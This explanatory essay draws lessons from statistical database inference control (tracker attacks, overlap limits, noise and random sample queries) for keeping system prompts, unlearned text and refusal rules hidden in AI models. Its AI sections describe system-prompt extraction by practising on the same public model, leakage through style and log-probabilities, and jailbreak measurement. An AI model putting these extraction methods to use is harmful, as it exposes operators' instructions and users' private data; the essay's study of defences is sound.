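# What statistical database inference control teaches about limiting extraction from AI systems

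## What statistical databases and AI systems try to keep hidden

Statistical inference control is a branch of computer security that tries to stop people from combining harmless answers to permitted questions to work out something the keeper of the data meant to hide. Census agencies had long dealt with this problem in the tables they published. Computer scientists took it up around 1970, as databases that people could query directly came into use.

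*Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) gives the example of an electrical engineering department with only one female professor. If the university publishes the total salary of all the professors and the total for the men, anyone can subtract one from the other to find her salary. The paper explains that innocuous statistics like these totals contain "small vestiges" of the data behind them, and someone who combines enough of these vestiges can work out the data.

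Companies that run AI language models now face a similar problem. They want the public to be able to ask their models almost anything, but they also want to keep some things hidden: the private instructions that steer a product, text that a developer has tried to remove from a model, and the exact rule that determines which requests a model refuses. Users can ask as many questions as they are willing to pay for, and a single answer may reveal very little.

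### Statistical databases and how they leak

A statistical database answers questions about groups of records while hiding individual records. *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (Adam and Wortmann, 1989), the standard survey of the early field, explains the idea with a hospital database that stores each patient's age, sex, employer, Social Security number and diagnosis. Doctors may read whole records, but researchers may only ask for statistics, such as how many patients fit some description.

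A researcher describes a group with a logical formula that joins conditions with AND, OR and NOT, such as (Age = 42) AND (Sex = male) AND (Employer = ABC). The matching records are called the query set, and the researcher gets back only a count, sum or average over that set.

Suppose one researcher wants to find out what is wrong with Mr. X. Adam and Wortmann call this person a snooper. They assume that passwords and permissions all work, and that the danger comes from an authorized user. The snooper knows that Mr. X is 42 and works for ABC, and first asks how many patients fit the formula above. If the answer is 1, that patient must be Mr. X. The snooper then adds a diagnosis of schizophrenia to the formula and asks again. The answer will be 1 if Mr. X has schizophrenia and 0 if he does not.

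Either way the snooper has learned something confidential, which is called a compromise. The compromise is exact if the snooper finds the value itself, such as the diagnosis or an income to the dollar. It is partial if the snooper only narrows the value down, as when the answer of 0 rules out one illness. For a number such as income, Adam and Wortmann count a partial compromise once the variance of the snooper's estimate falls below a threshold that the database administrator chooses. The acceptable amount of narrowing is therefore a matter of policy and depends on how sensitive the data are.

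The attack on Mr. X needed outside knowledge, meaning facts that the database never supplied. Adam and Wortmann call this supplementary knowledge. They treat assumptions about it as crucial to any defense, but a database's keeper can rarely find out what each user already knows. Even a query set of two people is risky because, as Denning and Schlorer point out, a user who knows one of the two values can subtract it from the total to get the other. According to an account quoted by Adam and Wortmann, the US Census Bureau gave the American Medical Association a statistical list of 188 Illinois doctors in 1963. The list was split into more than two dozen categories and then again by specialty and area, which made the groups so small that a reader could identify individual doctors.

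A keeper could stop all of this by answering nothing. The hard part is to protect the records and still give honest researchers what they came for, so Denning and Schlorer judge a control by the information it destroys and by its cost as well as by its security. Adam and Wortmann sort the practical methods into three families:

- Query restriction: the keeper refuses some questions, for instance those with very small query sets, and answers the rest exactly.
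- Data perturbation: the keeper alters the records and lets researchers query the altered version.
- Output perturbation: the keeper leaves the records alone and adds error to the answers.

The survey's fourth heading, the conceptual approach, covers models for analyzing the problem that contain no specific procedure for solving it. In 1989 no single method prevented both exact and partial compromise. Differential privacy, which limits mathematically how much any one record can change the probabilities of the answers, did not appear until 2006.

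### Three secrets in AI systems

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Most people use one through a chat window. Companies that build products on a model use its programming interface instead, through which their software sends the model a list of messages and receives a reply. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one such interface, shows that each message carries a label for its source, such as the developer or the end user. The model should follow the developer's instructions whatever the user writes. The user normally sees the conversation but not those instructions.

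Those instructions are called the system prompt, though OpenAI's newer models call them a developer message. A shop's system prompt might set the assistant's tone, list the products it may discuss and explain when to offer a refund. Some operators don't mind if people read it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes system prompts of its own. Other operators regard their instructions as property. The hidden text can also contain far more sensitive information. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, note that always-on assistants keep passwords and personal identifiers in files that the model reads before each answer. The user whose data is in those files may have the most to lose if it leaks.

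Researchers use different standards for what counts as extracting a system prompt. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) require the recovered text to score at least 0.80 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. This standard is close to exact compromise. Fairoze and colleagues use a weaker test, in which the attacker only has to correctly answer a yes-or-no question about the hidden text, such as whether it mentions a health condition, and can pass without recovering any full sentence.

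Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The facts and passages a model picks up from its training text are spread through the billions of numbers that make up the model, so nobody can simply delete a line. The request to unlearn may come from a person who wants private details removed or from a copyright holder. The developer may also have its own reasons, such as removing material that would help someone build a weapon. Extraction here means recovering the supposedly forgotten material. Kaneko and Baldwin tested this with pages from Wikibooks, a collection of free textbooks, that had been in the training data of a family of open models. They applied an unlearning method to the pages and then tried to make the models reproduce each page from its title alone, with the same 0.80 threshold for success.

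The third secret is safety behavior, which includes a model's refusals and filters and the rule that decides when they apply. Unlike with the other secrets, developers openly acknowledge having it. The model itself learns to decline certain requests, and developers can add filters around it. For example, OpenAI's interface lets a developer run a separate moderation model over the user's input and the reply, and block either one. Developers would like to hide the rule because someone who knows exactly what it allows can word a harmful request so that it is just barely permitted.

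Extraction can therefore mean learning the rule well enough to predict which requests will pass, or just getting one forbidden answer, which is known as a jailbreak. Kaneko and Baldwin measure jailbreaks, counting a success when an automatic classifier flags the model's reply as harmful. A jailbreak is easier to score than knowledge of the rule, but a person can find one by chance and know almost nothing about the rule.

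### What an outsider can see

At minimum, a user sees sampled text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature makes the choice more or less random. The same question can therefore get different answers, and a user who asks it many times learns roughly how likely each answer is.

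Some services show the probabilities themselves, as logarithms called log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's reference page, a developer can request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, each with its log-probability. An attacker who can only sample a model's answers needs thousands of tries to tell whether it would say "yes" 50% or 51% of the time, whereas log-probabilities show the difference at once. Access varies by model. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities.

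Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and that working may mention instructions or rules that the answer leaves out. Companies differ on whether to show it. OpenAI's interface doesn't return the raw reasoning, only a summary if the developer asks for one. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* describes a similar policy, in which a second model writes the summary and most recent Claude models omit it unless the developer requests it. DeepSeek's interface returns the chain of thought alongside the answer, according to its documentation page *Thinking Mode*.

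AI systems can also leak information unintentionally. Fairoze and colleagues note that features such as response length, formatting and shifts in style can vary with a secret in the model's context, even when the words don't reveal it. Someone watching the network traffic may also learn from packet sizes, so OpenAI by default pads streamed replies with random characters to make that harder.

### Leakage in bits

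Researchers need a common unit to compare leakage across such different channels, and they use the bit. Leakage is how much an answer reduces an observer's uncertainty about a secret. A secret with two equally likely values has one bit of uncertainty, and a secret with N equally likely values has log₂ N bits.

A four-digit code chosen at random has 10,000 possible values, so an observer who knows nothing about it starts with log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits of uncertainty, which is 3.32 bits per digit. If an answer reveals that the code is even, 5,000 possibilities remain and the uncertainty falls to 12.3 bits, so the answer has leaked one bit. An answer that reveals the first digit leaks 3.32 bits. Small leaks add up, and fourteen well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find the code, because fourteen bits can distinguish 16,384 possibilities.

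Answers are often unreliable, and the measure accounts for that. A reply that hints at whether the code is odd or even, and is right three times out of four, leaks about 0.19 bits on average. Kaneko and Baldwin measure this average with a standard quantity called mutual information, which they write I(Z;T). T is what the attacker wants to know, and Z is everything the attacker sees in reply to one question. Z can be the text alone, or the text with log-probabilities, visible reasoning or both. Repetition does not always add leakage, since a user who hears twice, reliably, that the code is even has still learned only one bit.

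Smith (2009), in *On the foundations of quantitative information flow*, argues that average leakage does not bound the real threat, and proposes measuring the chance of guessing the secret in one try instead. Suppose one system prints the whole four-digit code one time in ten and otherwise prints nothing, while another always narrows the code down to 4,000 possibilities. Both leak about 1.3 bits on average, yet an attacker's best single guess is right about 10% of the time with the first system and 0.025% of the time with the second. Bits are a good way to compare channels, but a keeper who cares about the worst case also needs to know the chance of a correct single guess.

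### Where the two settings differ

A database hides one record among many. If a hospital has 10,000 patients, removing one barely changes the average age, so in principle the hospital can publish the average and reveal almost nothing about that patient. A system prompt can't be hidden this way, because the model reads it before every answer and the operator wrote it to shape those answers. Fairoze and colleagues told eight commercial models to protect a random number and then gave them unrelated tasks. All eight refused to reveal the number when asked directly, but it still affected what they wrote, and a trained decoder could recover short numbers from most of the models. Unlearned text is more like a patient's record, since it began as one document among a great many. A safety rule differs from both because every reply shows whether the rule allowed that particular request.

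The questions also differ in form. A database query is a formula, so the keeper can compute the set of records it covers, count them and check how far this query set overlaps with the last one. Questions to a model are in ordinary language and have no equivalent of a query set, and a user may request the same information in two questions that share no words. The replies also differ. A database count has a true value, so a keeper who adds noise can say exactly how large the error is, but there is no such scale for a paragraph of advice from a model.

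Outside knowledge also takes a new form. The snooper at the hospital knew a few facts about Mr. X but could not practice on a second hospital where the patients' diagnoses were already known. Someone who attacks a product built on a public model can practice on that same model. In the method of Fairoze and colleagues, the attacker writes a prompt containing an invented secret, asks the model harmless questions, and learns how its answers change with the secret. The attacker then turns to the real target. The attacker must know how long the target's secret is, but does not need its exact system prompt. Only the company that provides the model can see the practice questions, because they never reach the operator under attack.

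## Refusing narrow questions, and the tracker attack, 1970–1980

The attack on Mr. X in the hospital database follows a recipe that Lance Hoffman and W. F. Miller published in 1970. In *The Tracker* (1979), Denning, Denning and Schwartz describe it as a simple algorithm that needs only counts and conditions joined by AND. It works because the database will answer a count even when only one record matches. The natural defense, known as query-set-size control, is for the keeper to choose a minimum size, k, and refuse to answer when fewer than k records match.

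A minimum size doesn't stop every version of the attack. If 30 patients fit a description, and the count is still 30 after the snooper adds a diagnosis, then all 30 have that diagnosis, including the one the snooper cares about. But this works only when everyone who fits the description happens to share the diagnosis. Denning and colleagues asked whether a snooper could reliably get around the minimum, and they worked out their attacks on an invented college with 12 employees.

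| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | 20 |
| Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | 15 |
| Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 |
| Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | 15 |
| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | 18 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | 22 |
| Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | 10 |
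| Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | 18 |
| Irons | F | Computer science | Student | 3 |
| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | 20 |
| Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 |
| Lord | M | Computer science | Student | 3 |

### Why large query sets are risky too

Suppose k is 2, and a snooper who knows that Dodd is a female computer science professor wants her salary. Nobody else fits that description, so the keeper refuses the direct question. The snooper can instead ask for the total salary of all 12 employees, which is $194,000, and then for the total for everyone except female computer science professors, which is $179,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

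The second of those questions covers 11 people, far above the minimum, but subtracting its answer from the total for all 12 reveals the value for the one person it leaves out. The keeper therefore also needs an upper limit. In a database of n records, the keeper answers only if the query set has at least k and at most n − k records, which here means 2 to 10. If k exceeded n/2, the keeper could never answer anything.

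The rule is easy to apply because the keeper only has to count the matching records and does not need a history of each user's questions.

### The individual tracker

Jan Schlorer found a way around both limits. *Identification and Retrieval of Personal Records from a Statistical Data Bank* (1975) presents a technique for retrieving a person's complete record despite the usual restrictions on output. It works if the query language offers AND with either NOT or OR.

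The snooper starts by splitting the description of the target into two parts, A and B. The full description, C, is then "A AND B". The snooper asks about everyone who fits A, and then about everyone who fits A but not B. The formula "A AND NOT B" is the tracker, T. The answers differ only by the people who fit both parts, so

q(C) = q(A) − q(T)

where q stands for a count or a sum over the matching records. The keeper will answer both questions if each group has between k and n − k members.

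For Dodd, A can be "female" and B can be "computer science professor". Five women work at the college and earn a total of $90,000. The four who are not computer science professors earn a total of $75,000. Subtracting leaves one woman, Dodd, who earns $15,000.

Schlorer's original version used only counts, so the snooper had to guess the salary and check each guess. The snooper first asks how many women either fit T or earn $25,000. The answer is 4, the same as for T alone, so Dodd does not earn $25,000. When the snooper tries $15,000 instead, the answer rises to 5, which confirms that Dodd earns $15,000. Denning and colleagues credit Palme with the version that uses sums and gets the salary in one subtraction.

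If too few people fit A or T, the snooper can add the same unrelated group to both questions, and this padding cancels in the subtraction. Denning and Schlorer give an example in which the snooper pads a group of one with a group of seven and computes 8 − 7 = 1. This arithmetic is exact, but someone combining harmless answers from an AI model has no equally exact method.

The individual tracker has two weaknesses. The snooper needs a new tracker for every target, and must know enough to single the target out. Someone who knows only that Dodd is a woman in the computer science department can't distinguish her from Irons, and can learn that one of them earns $15,000 but not which one. In practice, the snooper may not need to know much. Schlorer found that ten or fewer characteristics uniquely identified 98 of 100 records chosen at random from a medical database.

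### The general tracker

Denning and colleagues removed the need for a new tracker each time. They define a general tracker as any formula T whose query set has at least 2k and at most n − 2k records. With 12 employees and k = 2, that means 4 to 8 records. "Male" matches seven employees, so it is a general tracker. One worked example in the paper prints the upper limit for trackers as 9 and the upper limit for answerable queries as 11, but the paper's formulas give 8 and 10.

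The snooper finds Dodd's salary as follows:

1. Ask about the men and then about everyone who is not male. The counts are 7 and 5, which add up to 12 employees. The salary totals are $104,000 and $90,000, which add up to $194,000.
2. Ask about everyone who is either a female computer science professor or male. This group has 8 members, who earn $119,000.
3. Ask about everyone who is either a female computer science professor or not male. This group has 5 members, who earn $90,000.
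4. Add the answers from steps 2 and 3, and subtract the totals for the whole college.

The count is 8 + 5 − 12 = 1, which confirms that only one person fits the description. The salary is 119 + 90 − 194 = 15, or $15,000. This works because the groups in steps 2 and 3 together include Dodd twice and every other employee once, so subtracting the whole college leaves only Dodd.

The general formula begins with the total for the whole database, which the keeper would refuse to give directly:

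Q = q(T) + q(NOT T)

If the forbidden group C has fewer than k members, then

q(C) = q(C OR T) + q(C OR NOT T) − Q

If C has more than n − k members, the snooper applies the same method to the few people outside C and subtracts them from the total, which gives

q(C) = 2Q − q(NOT C OR T) − q(NOT C OR NOT T)

For example, the keeper will not give the total salary of everyone who is male or a professor, because that group has 11 members and excludes only Irons. The formula gives that total as 2 × 194 − 107 − 90 = 191, in thousands of dollars.

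If the tracker T has between 2k and n − 2k members, the keeper will answer the padded questions. A forbidden small group has fewer than k members, so adding it to a tracker with at most n − 2k members gives fewer than n − k, which is within the permitted range. The snooper also has to pad with "NOT T". That group must have at most n − 2k members too, so T needs at least 2k.

The snooper needs at most six questions for a single statistic, and can reuse Q for the next target. Finding the tracker requires no knowledge of any particular person. The snooper must still be able to describe Dodd, but the tracker "male" works just as well against Irons, Lord or anyone else.

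### Which databases have trackers

No general tracker can exist if k is more than a quarter of n, because the range from 2k to n − 2k is then empty. For smaller k, Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker always exists if the records fall into at least 2k + 1 classes that formulas can distinguish (five classes when k = 2).

The proof starts by picking 4k records, with at least one from each class. The classes then average fewer than two of these records each, which guarantees that some combination of classes contains exactly 2k of the picked records. A formula that selects those classes matches at least 2k records in the whole database. It matches at most n − 2k, because only n − 4k records were not picked. The formula is therefore a general tracker.

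With fewer classes, whether a general tracker exists depends on the class sizes. Suppose there are eight records and k = 2, so that a tracker must match exactly four. If there are two classes of four, either one is a tracker. If the classes have one, one, one and five members, no combination adds up to four, so there is no general tracker. Real databases usually have far more variety than this. Variety also makes a database useful for research, so the most useful databases are also the most likely to have trackers.

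A keeper might respond by raising k. With k = 4, the college database answers only questions about 4 to 8 people, and no general tracker exists. Denning and colleagues then use a double tracker, a pair of formulas T and U in which everyone who fits T also fits U. T must match between k and n − 2k records and U between 2k and n − k. The formula for a small group becomes

q(C) = q(U) + q(C OR T) − q(T) − q(U AND NOT (C AND T))

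Here T can be "mathematics", which has four members, and U can be "professor", which has eight. All four questions are within the limits, and Dodd's salary in thousands of dollars is 158 + 98 − 83 − 158 = 15.

Double trackers can exist when k is at most n/3. Above that, the keeper refuses questions about more than two thirds of the possible group sizes, yet individual trackers usually exist even when k is close to n/2. Denning and colleagues concluded that such severe limits would ruin the database for statistics and still not secure its records.

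### How hard trackers are to find

A snooper who knows ten characteristics of a target can try every way of splitting them into two parts, using at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, questions, and will find an individual tracker if any split yields one. General trackers are often much easier to find. Schlorer calculated that if all the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible query sets are trackers, so almost any guess would find one. Real categories are rarely so even, and in 1979 nobody had made a definitive study of real databases.

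Dorothy Denning and Schlorer gave a stronger result in *A Fast Procedure for Finding a Tracker in a Statistical Database* (1980). Their procedure works when the database doesn't contain too many identical records. The number of questions it needs grows no faster than log₂ S, where S is the number of different records the categories allow. For example, 20 yes-or-no attributes allow about a million different records, and log₂ of a million is about 20. In experiments, the procedure often found a tracker after a few questions.

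Restricting the query language doesn't help much either. If a keeper bans OR, a snooper can still count the people who fit "A OR B" by adding the counts for A and B and subtracting the count for "A AND B". Friedman and Hoffman proposed a more careful rule, under which the keeper also checks the sizes of other groups that the snooper could calculate from the answer. Denning and Schlorer found this rule restrictive and demanding to enforce. If users can write arbitrary formulas, the keeper must check every combination of values for the attributes in the question, and refuse the whole table of statistics if any combination matches just one person. At the college, the keeper would have to refuse every question that uses sex, department and position together, because one combination matches only Dodd.

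### Limiting the overlap between questions

All these attacks compare groups that share most of their members. The group of men and the group "male or a female computer science professor" share seven people and differ only by Dodd. In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) asked how much protection a keeper could get by limiting this overlap.

Their model is simpler than a real database. In each question, the user chooses exactly k of the n people and asks for the sum of their values. No two questions may share more than r people. The user already knows l of the values, and compromises the database by working out one more.

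Without a limit on overlap between questions, two questions can be enough to reveal a person's salary. A user who knows Adams's salary asks for the total salary of Adams and a group of colleagues, then asks again with Dodd in place of Adams. Adding the change in the total to Adams's salary gives Dodd's salary.

With the limit, the user needs more questions, and a counting argument gives a minimum. To isolate one salary, the user must add and subtract answers until every other unknown salary cancels. A salary that appears in only one of the answers has nothing to cancel against, so each unwanted unknown must appear in at least two questions. The first question contains k salaries. At most l of these are already known and one may be the target, which leaves at least k − (l + 1) that must appear again later. Each later question can repeat at most r of them. The total number of questions is therefore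 at least

1 + (k − (l + 1))/r

For k = 100, r = 1 and l = 0, the user needs at least 100 questions. If r rises to 10, the minimum drops to 11. Outside knowledge also lowers the minimum. A user who already knows k − 1 of the values may need only one question.

Dobkin and colleagues also found an attack for r = 1 and l = 0 that takes 2k − 1 questions, just under twice the minimum. The user arranges k(k − 1) people in a grid with k − 1 rows and k columns, leaving out the target. The user asks for the total of each row, then the total of each column with the target added. The grid below applies this to the college, with k = 3 and Dodd as the target. Salaries are in thousands of dollars, and the user sees only the five totals.

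| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Adams, 20 | Baker, 15 | Cook, 25 | 60 |
| Row 2 | Engel, 18 | Flynn, 22 | Grady, 10 | 50 |
| Column total with Dodd added | 53 | 52 | 50 | |

A row and a column share one person, and two columns share only Dodd, so every question is within the limit. The column totals add up to 155 and the row totals to 110. Subtracting one from the other cancels the salaries in the grid and leaves 45, which is three times Dodd's salary.

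With k = 100, the same attack takes 199 questions and needs a database of at least 9,901 people. A program can ask 199 questions quickly, and Adam and Wortmann judged that, for typical values of k and r, the minimum doesn't hinder a snooper in practice. Answering with medians instead of sums doesn't prevent disclosure. Dobkin and colleagues showed that, with no limit on overlap between questions, a user can determine some value exactly with at most 3(k + 1)/2 + 2 median questions, or 17 when k = 9.

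### What overlap limits can protect, and at what cost

The keeper can also use this minimum to protect the database. If the keeper limits overlap to one person, requires groups of 100 and cuts each user off after 99 questions, a user who starts with no values can't work out any of them exactly. Dobkin and colleagues took this as evidence that bounding both the overlap and the number of questions can protect a database. The guarantee covers only exact values, so a user might still be able to narrow a value down.

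Some databases are too small for the attack to work. Each new question can repeat so few people that it has to bring in many new ones, and the user may run out of people before everything cancels. For r = 1 and l = 0, this protects any database with fewer than k(k + 1)/2 records. With k = 5 that limit is 15, so the college, with 12 records, would be safe. But the keeper could then answer at most three different questions. Three groups of five, no two sharing more than one person, cover at least 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 people, which is everyone in the college, and a fourth group would need at least two more.

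Larger databases can answer more questions under an overlap limit, but the limit still conflicts with ordinary research. A researcher may well want the average for all patients and the average for those who received a certain treatment, but the limit rules out publishing figures for both a group and a substantial part of it. A hospital that released one total for its whole database would have to refuse most other questions. Denning and Schlorer concluded that overlap control lost so much information that it was of no practical interest.

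Adam and Wortmann point out that enforcing the limit also requires the keeper to compare each new question with all of that user's earlier ones, and that the method fails against collusion, in which several users pool their answers. One user can ask for the total salary of 100 people, and another can ask for the total after one person in the group is replaced. Neither has broken the overlap limit, but if they know the salary of one of the two people swapped, they can work out the other's.

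## Adding noise to the answers, 1978–1989

By the late 1970s, most research on refusing questions had produced disappointing results. Denning and Schlorer recall that every control seemed easy to get around, kept too much from honest researchers or took too much computation. The attacks all relied on exact answers. Subtracting $179,000 from $194,000 gives Dodd's salary only because both totals are exact. If each total could be wrong by up to 3%, the totals would still be useful to a researcher, but the difference could be anywhere from about $4,000 to $26,000.

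Census agencies already gave up some accuracy for privacy. Denning notes in *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (1980) that the US Census Bureau released the 1960 census on tape as a random sample of one record in 1,000. A hospital with 5,000 patients can't use this method, because it would have only five records to release. Designers of smaller databases instead looked for ways to add a small error to each answer.

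### Averaging away the noise

The simplest method is to add a new random number to every answer. The numbers average zero, so the answers are right on average. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and a snooper asks how many patients fit Mr. X's description and have schizophrenia. The true count is 0 or 1, but the answer might be −7 or 12, so the snooper learns almost nothing from it.

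The snooper can simply ask again. Independent errors tend to cancel, and the average of m answers has a standard deviation of

10/√m

The average is typically off by 1 after 100 questions and by 0.1 after 10,000. After 10,000 questions, it is therefore close to either 0 or 1, and the snooper knows Mr. X's diagnosis. Doubling the noise only means the snooper must ask four times as many questions. Asking a language model the same question many times works in a similar way.

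The remedy is to add the same noise to the answer whenever the same question is asked, so that asking 10,000 times reveals no more than asking once. The computer calculates the noise from the question with a pseudorandom function, a fixed procedure whose results look random.

However, the snooper can word the same question in many ways. "Male and at least 50" selects the same people as "not (female or under 50)", but the formula is different, so the computer produces different noise. The snooper can also add "or (male and pregnant)", which changes the formula without adding any people. The keeper would like to reduce all equivalent formulas to one standard form, but Denning points out that this is computationally intractable.

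The keeper can instead calculate the noise from the records that match, so that rewording a question doesn't change the noise. This requires going through the records twice, and a snooper can still average estimates made by splitting the group in different ways. To count the women, the snooper can add the number who are pregnant to the number who are not, then add the number under 20 to the number who are 20 or older. Each split gives a new estimate of the same total and takes at least two questions. Denning's only suggestion for stopping this was to monitor users for systematic attacks.

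### Random sample queries

Denning's own method changes which records go into the answer. The computer calculates each answer from a random sample of the query set, as follows:

1. It gives every record a string of bits that looks random, for instance by encrypting the record's identifier.
2. It turns the user's formula into a pattern such as ?10?1???, where a question mark accepts either bit.
3. It finds the records that fit the formula and leaves out any whose string matches the pattern. A record with the string 11011000 matches this one, so the computer leaves it out.
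4. It calculates a relative frequency or an average from the remaining records.

A pattern with three fixed bits matches one string in eight, so the sample keeps seven eighths of the records on average. Denning called this share p and tested values from 0.5 to 0.9375. To estimate a count, the computer divides the number of records in the sample by p. If the sample has 690 records and p is 0.875, the estimate is about 789.

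Repeating a question produces the same pattern, sample and answer. A small change in the formula produces a very different pattern, so the samples for two questions about almost the same people leave out different records.

This stops trackers, which need the padding to cancel exactly. Suppose a snooper pads a question about one person with 500 others, and p is 0.9375. Each sample leaves out about 31 people, so the estimated count is typically wrong by about six, but the snooper is looking for a difference of one. Denning simulated 50 tracker attacks at each of three database sizes. The right count was always 1, but the snooper's estimate was wrong by an average of 2.2 with 100 records, 4.5 with 500 and 7.6 with 1,000. Estimates of the target's confidential value were wrong by 442% to 589% on average.

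Honest researchers do much better because they want statistics about whole groups. For a group of n people, the typical relative error in a count is

√((1 − p)/(np))

With p = 0.5, this is 10% for a group of 100 and 33% for a group of nine. With p = 0.9375, it is 1% for a group of 667.

A snooper can still average the answers to differently worded versions of a question. To find a count to within one record with 95% confidence, the snooper needs about 15n(1 − p)/p versions. Finding one person's value with a tracker takes more, as the table shows. The figures for values assume that values are evenly spread, that the target's value is near the average and that the snooper already knows every other number in the tracker formula. A real attack would therefore need more questions.

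| What the snooper wants | Group size | Questions, p = 0.5 | Questions, p = 0.9375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A count to within one record | 100 | 1,500 | 100 |
| One person's value to within 10% | 100 | 12,800 | 853 |
| One person's value to within 10% | 10,000 | 1,280,000 | 85,300 |

Larger groups therefore give researchers more accurate statistics and are harder to attack. Denning thought an attack required too many questions for someone working by hand, but acknowledged that a computer might generate them.

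Small groups remain a problem. If only Mr. X fits a description and p is 0.9375, the sample will include him 15 times out of 16, so the original attack on his diagnosis usually works. Lowering p for small groups makes their statistics much less accurate, and Denning suggested that it may be best to bring back a minimum query-set size. Adam and Wortmann add that the keeper should apply this minimum to the sample. If the keeper applies it to the full group, a snooper can widen a query to include a set of people one short of the minimum. The keeper will then answer only if someone outside that set fits the original description, so the snooper learns whether anyone does.

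### Adding a random record

In *Randomizing, a Practical Method for Protecting Statistical Databases Against Compromise* (1982), Leiss proposed adding records instead of leaving them out. When a user asks for the average of k records, the computer picks one more at random and returns the average of all k + 1. In simulations with five records, the error averaged 8.9% and reached 140% in the worst case. With 100 records, the worst error was 1.4%.

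Leiss then simulated a snooper who repeats each question 1,000 times and uses the averaged answers to work out one person's value. With groups of 100 and a simple random choice of the extra record, repetition raised the snooper's chance of getting within 16% of the true value from 16% to 95%. So Leiss made the choice depend on the confidential data. The computer draws two candidates, and a calculation on the values in the question determines whether it takes the one with the higher or the lower number in the database. With this method, repetition lowered the snooper's chance from 16% to about 5%, because averaging removed the random part of the error but left a systematic part that the snooper couldn't see.

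The protection makes the answers less accurate. Leiss also tried requiring the extra record to be close to the group's true average. For groups of five, one version of this rule cut the worst error from 140% to 21%, but it also let a snooper who repeated each question 1,000 times get within 16% of the true value 75% of the time, up from 38%. The simulations also assumed that the snooper knew none of the values in advance, which favors the method, since a snooper in a hospital or a workplace may well know some.

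### Rounding

A keeper can also round every answer to a multiple of some base, such as 5. The same count then always gives the same answer, so repeating the question is useless, but a snooper can sometimes work out the exact count by finding where the rounded answer changes. Suppose the answer is 10, which could stand for any count from 8 to 12. The snooper widens the question to include one person known to be outside the group, and the answer jumps to 15. The original count must have been 12.

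Random rounding makes this harder. It turns 12 into 10 with probability 3/5 and into 15 with probability 2/5. The answer is right on average, so the snooper can recover 12 by averaging repeated answers. A third version, controlled rounding, is for published tables. When it changes one cell, it also changes three others to keep the row and column totals correct. Adam and Wortmann did not consider rounding effective by itself, but they thought it promising when combined with other methods.

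### Databases that lie

All these methods keep the answers close to the truth. Demillo, Dobkin and Lipton (1978), in *Even Data Bases That Lie Can Be Compromised*, showed that users can compromise a database with a series of questions about medians, even if it may give false answers. The median of a group with an odd number of members is one member's value, so a database can lie plausibly by returning another member's value.

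A simple model shows why such lies can fail. Suppose no two people have the same salary. The user names any k people, and the database must return one of their salaries, but the keeper chooses which. The user knows these rules and wants to match one salary to its owner.

Suppose a database holds the salaries of eight people and a user can ask about any three of them at a time, which makes 56 possible questions. If the keeper answers several questions with $20,000, the person who earns it must be in all of those groups. If only one person is in all of them, the user has found the owner. To prevent this, the same two people, at least, must be in every group that receives the same answer. But any two people appear together in only six groups of three, so the keeper can safely use each salary at most six times. Eight salaries are therefore enough for only 48 of the 56 questions, and answering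 all 56 must reveal who earns at least one of the salaries.

The same counting argument works for any k if there are more than k² − k + 1 people. The user can't choose whose salary they learn, but the keeper has no way to protect everyone. The argument depends on the answer always being a real salary from the group. Random noise usually produces a number that is nobody's salary, so the argument doesn't rule out noise as a defense.

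### The 1989 comparison

Adam and Wortmann compared the methods that researchers had proposed by the late 1980s. They used seven criteria:

- security against exact and partial compromise
- robustness against a snooper's outside knowledge
- suitability for both numbers and categories
- suitability for more than one confidential attribute
- suitability for databases that change
- richness of the information that users receive
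- cost, including the effort of teaching users how the method works

Richness includes both the number of statistics the keeper releases and their quality. An answer is biased if it is wrong on average, and imprecise if it varies widely. Answers are inconsistent if, for example, the same question gets two different ones.

They chose four methods as the most promising for databases that change and that people query directly. All four prevent exact compromise and let the database's keeper reduce the risk of partial compromise by accepting less precise answers. Two of them alter the records instead of the answers.

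| Method | What changes | Confidential data it suits | Bias | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample queries | Answers | Numbers and categories, several attributes | None | Low |
| Varying noise | Answers | Numbers, one attribute or several independent ones | None | Low |
| Fixed noise in the records | Records | Numbers, one attribute | Serious | Moderate |
| Randomized yes-or-no values | Records | Categories, one attribute | None | Moderate |

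Leland Beck designed the varying noise in 1980 to resist averaging. It adds several layers of noise that change at different speeds. In the recommended version, the fastest layer changes with every answer, and each slower layer changes once for every three changes of the layer before it. A snooper can average away the fast layers, but the slow ones still shift the result. With 30 layers, the typical error in a count is about 9.5, and a snooper needs 3³⁰ questions, or about 200 trillion, to bring it down to 1. With independent noise of the same size, 90 questions are enough. But Beck's method is hard to explain to users, and Adam and Wortmann found it less robust than the other methods against outside knowledge.

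The randomized yes-or-no values come from a survey technique that Stanley Warner published in 1965. The computer randomizes each person's value once, flipping it with a fixed probability such as 20%, and stores the result. If 30 of 100 patients are addicted to drugs, about 24 of them and 14 of the others will have a recorded "yes", for a total of 38. Anyone who knows the flipping rate can work back from 38 to 30. Adam and Wortmann ranked this method highest for the security of counts, because even a snooper who finds someone's stored value can't be sure that it is true. However, a recorded "yes" still quadruples the odds that the person is addicted.

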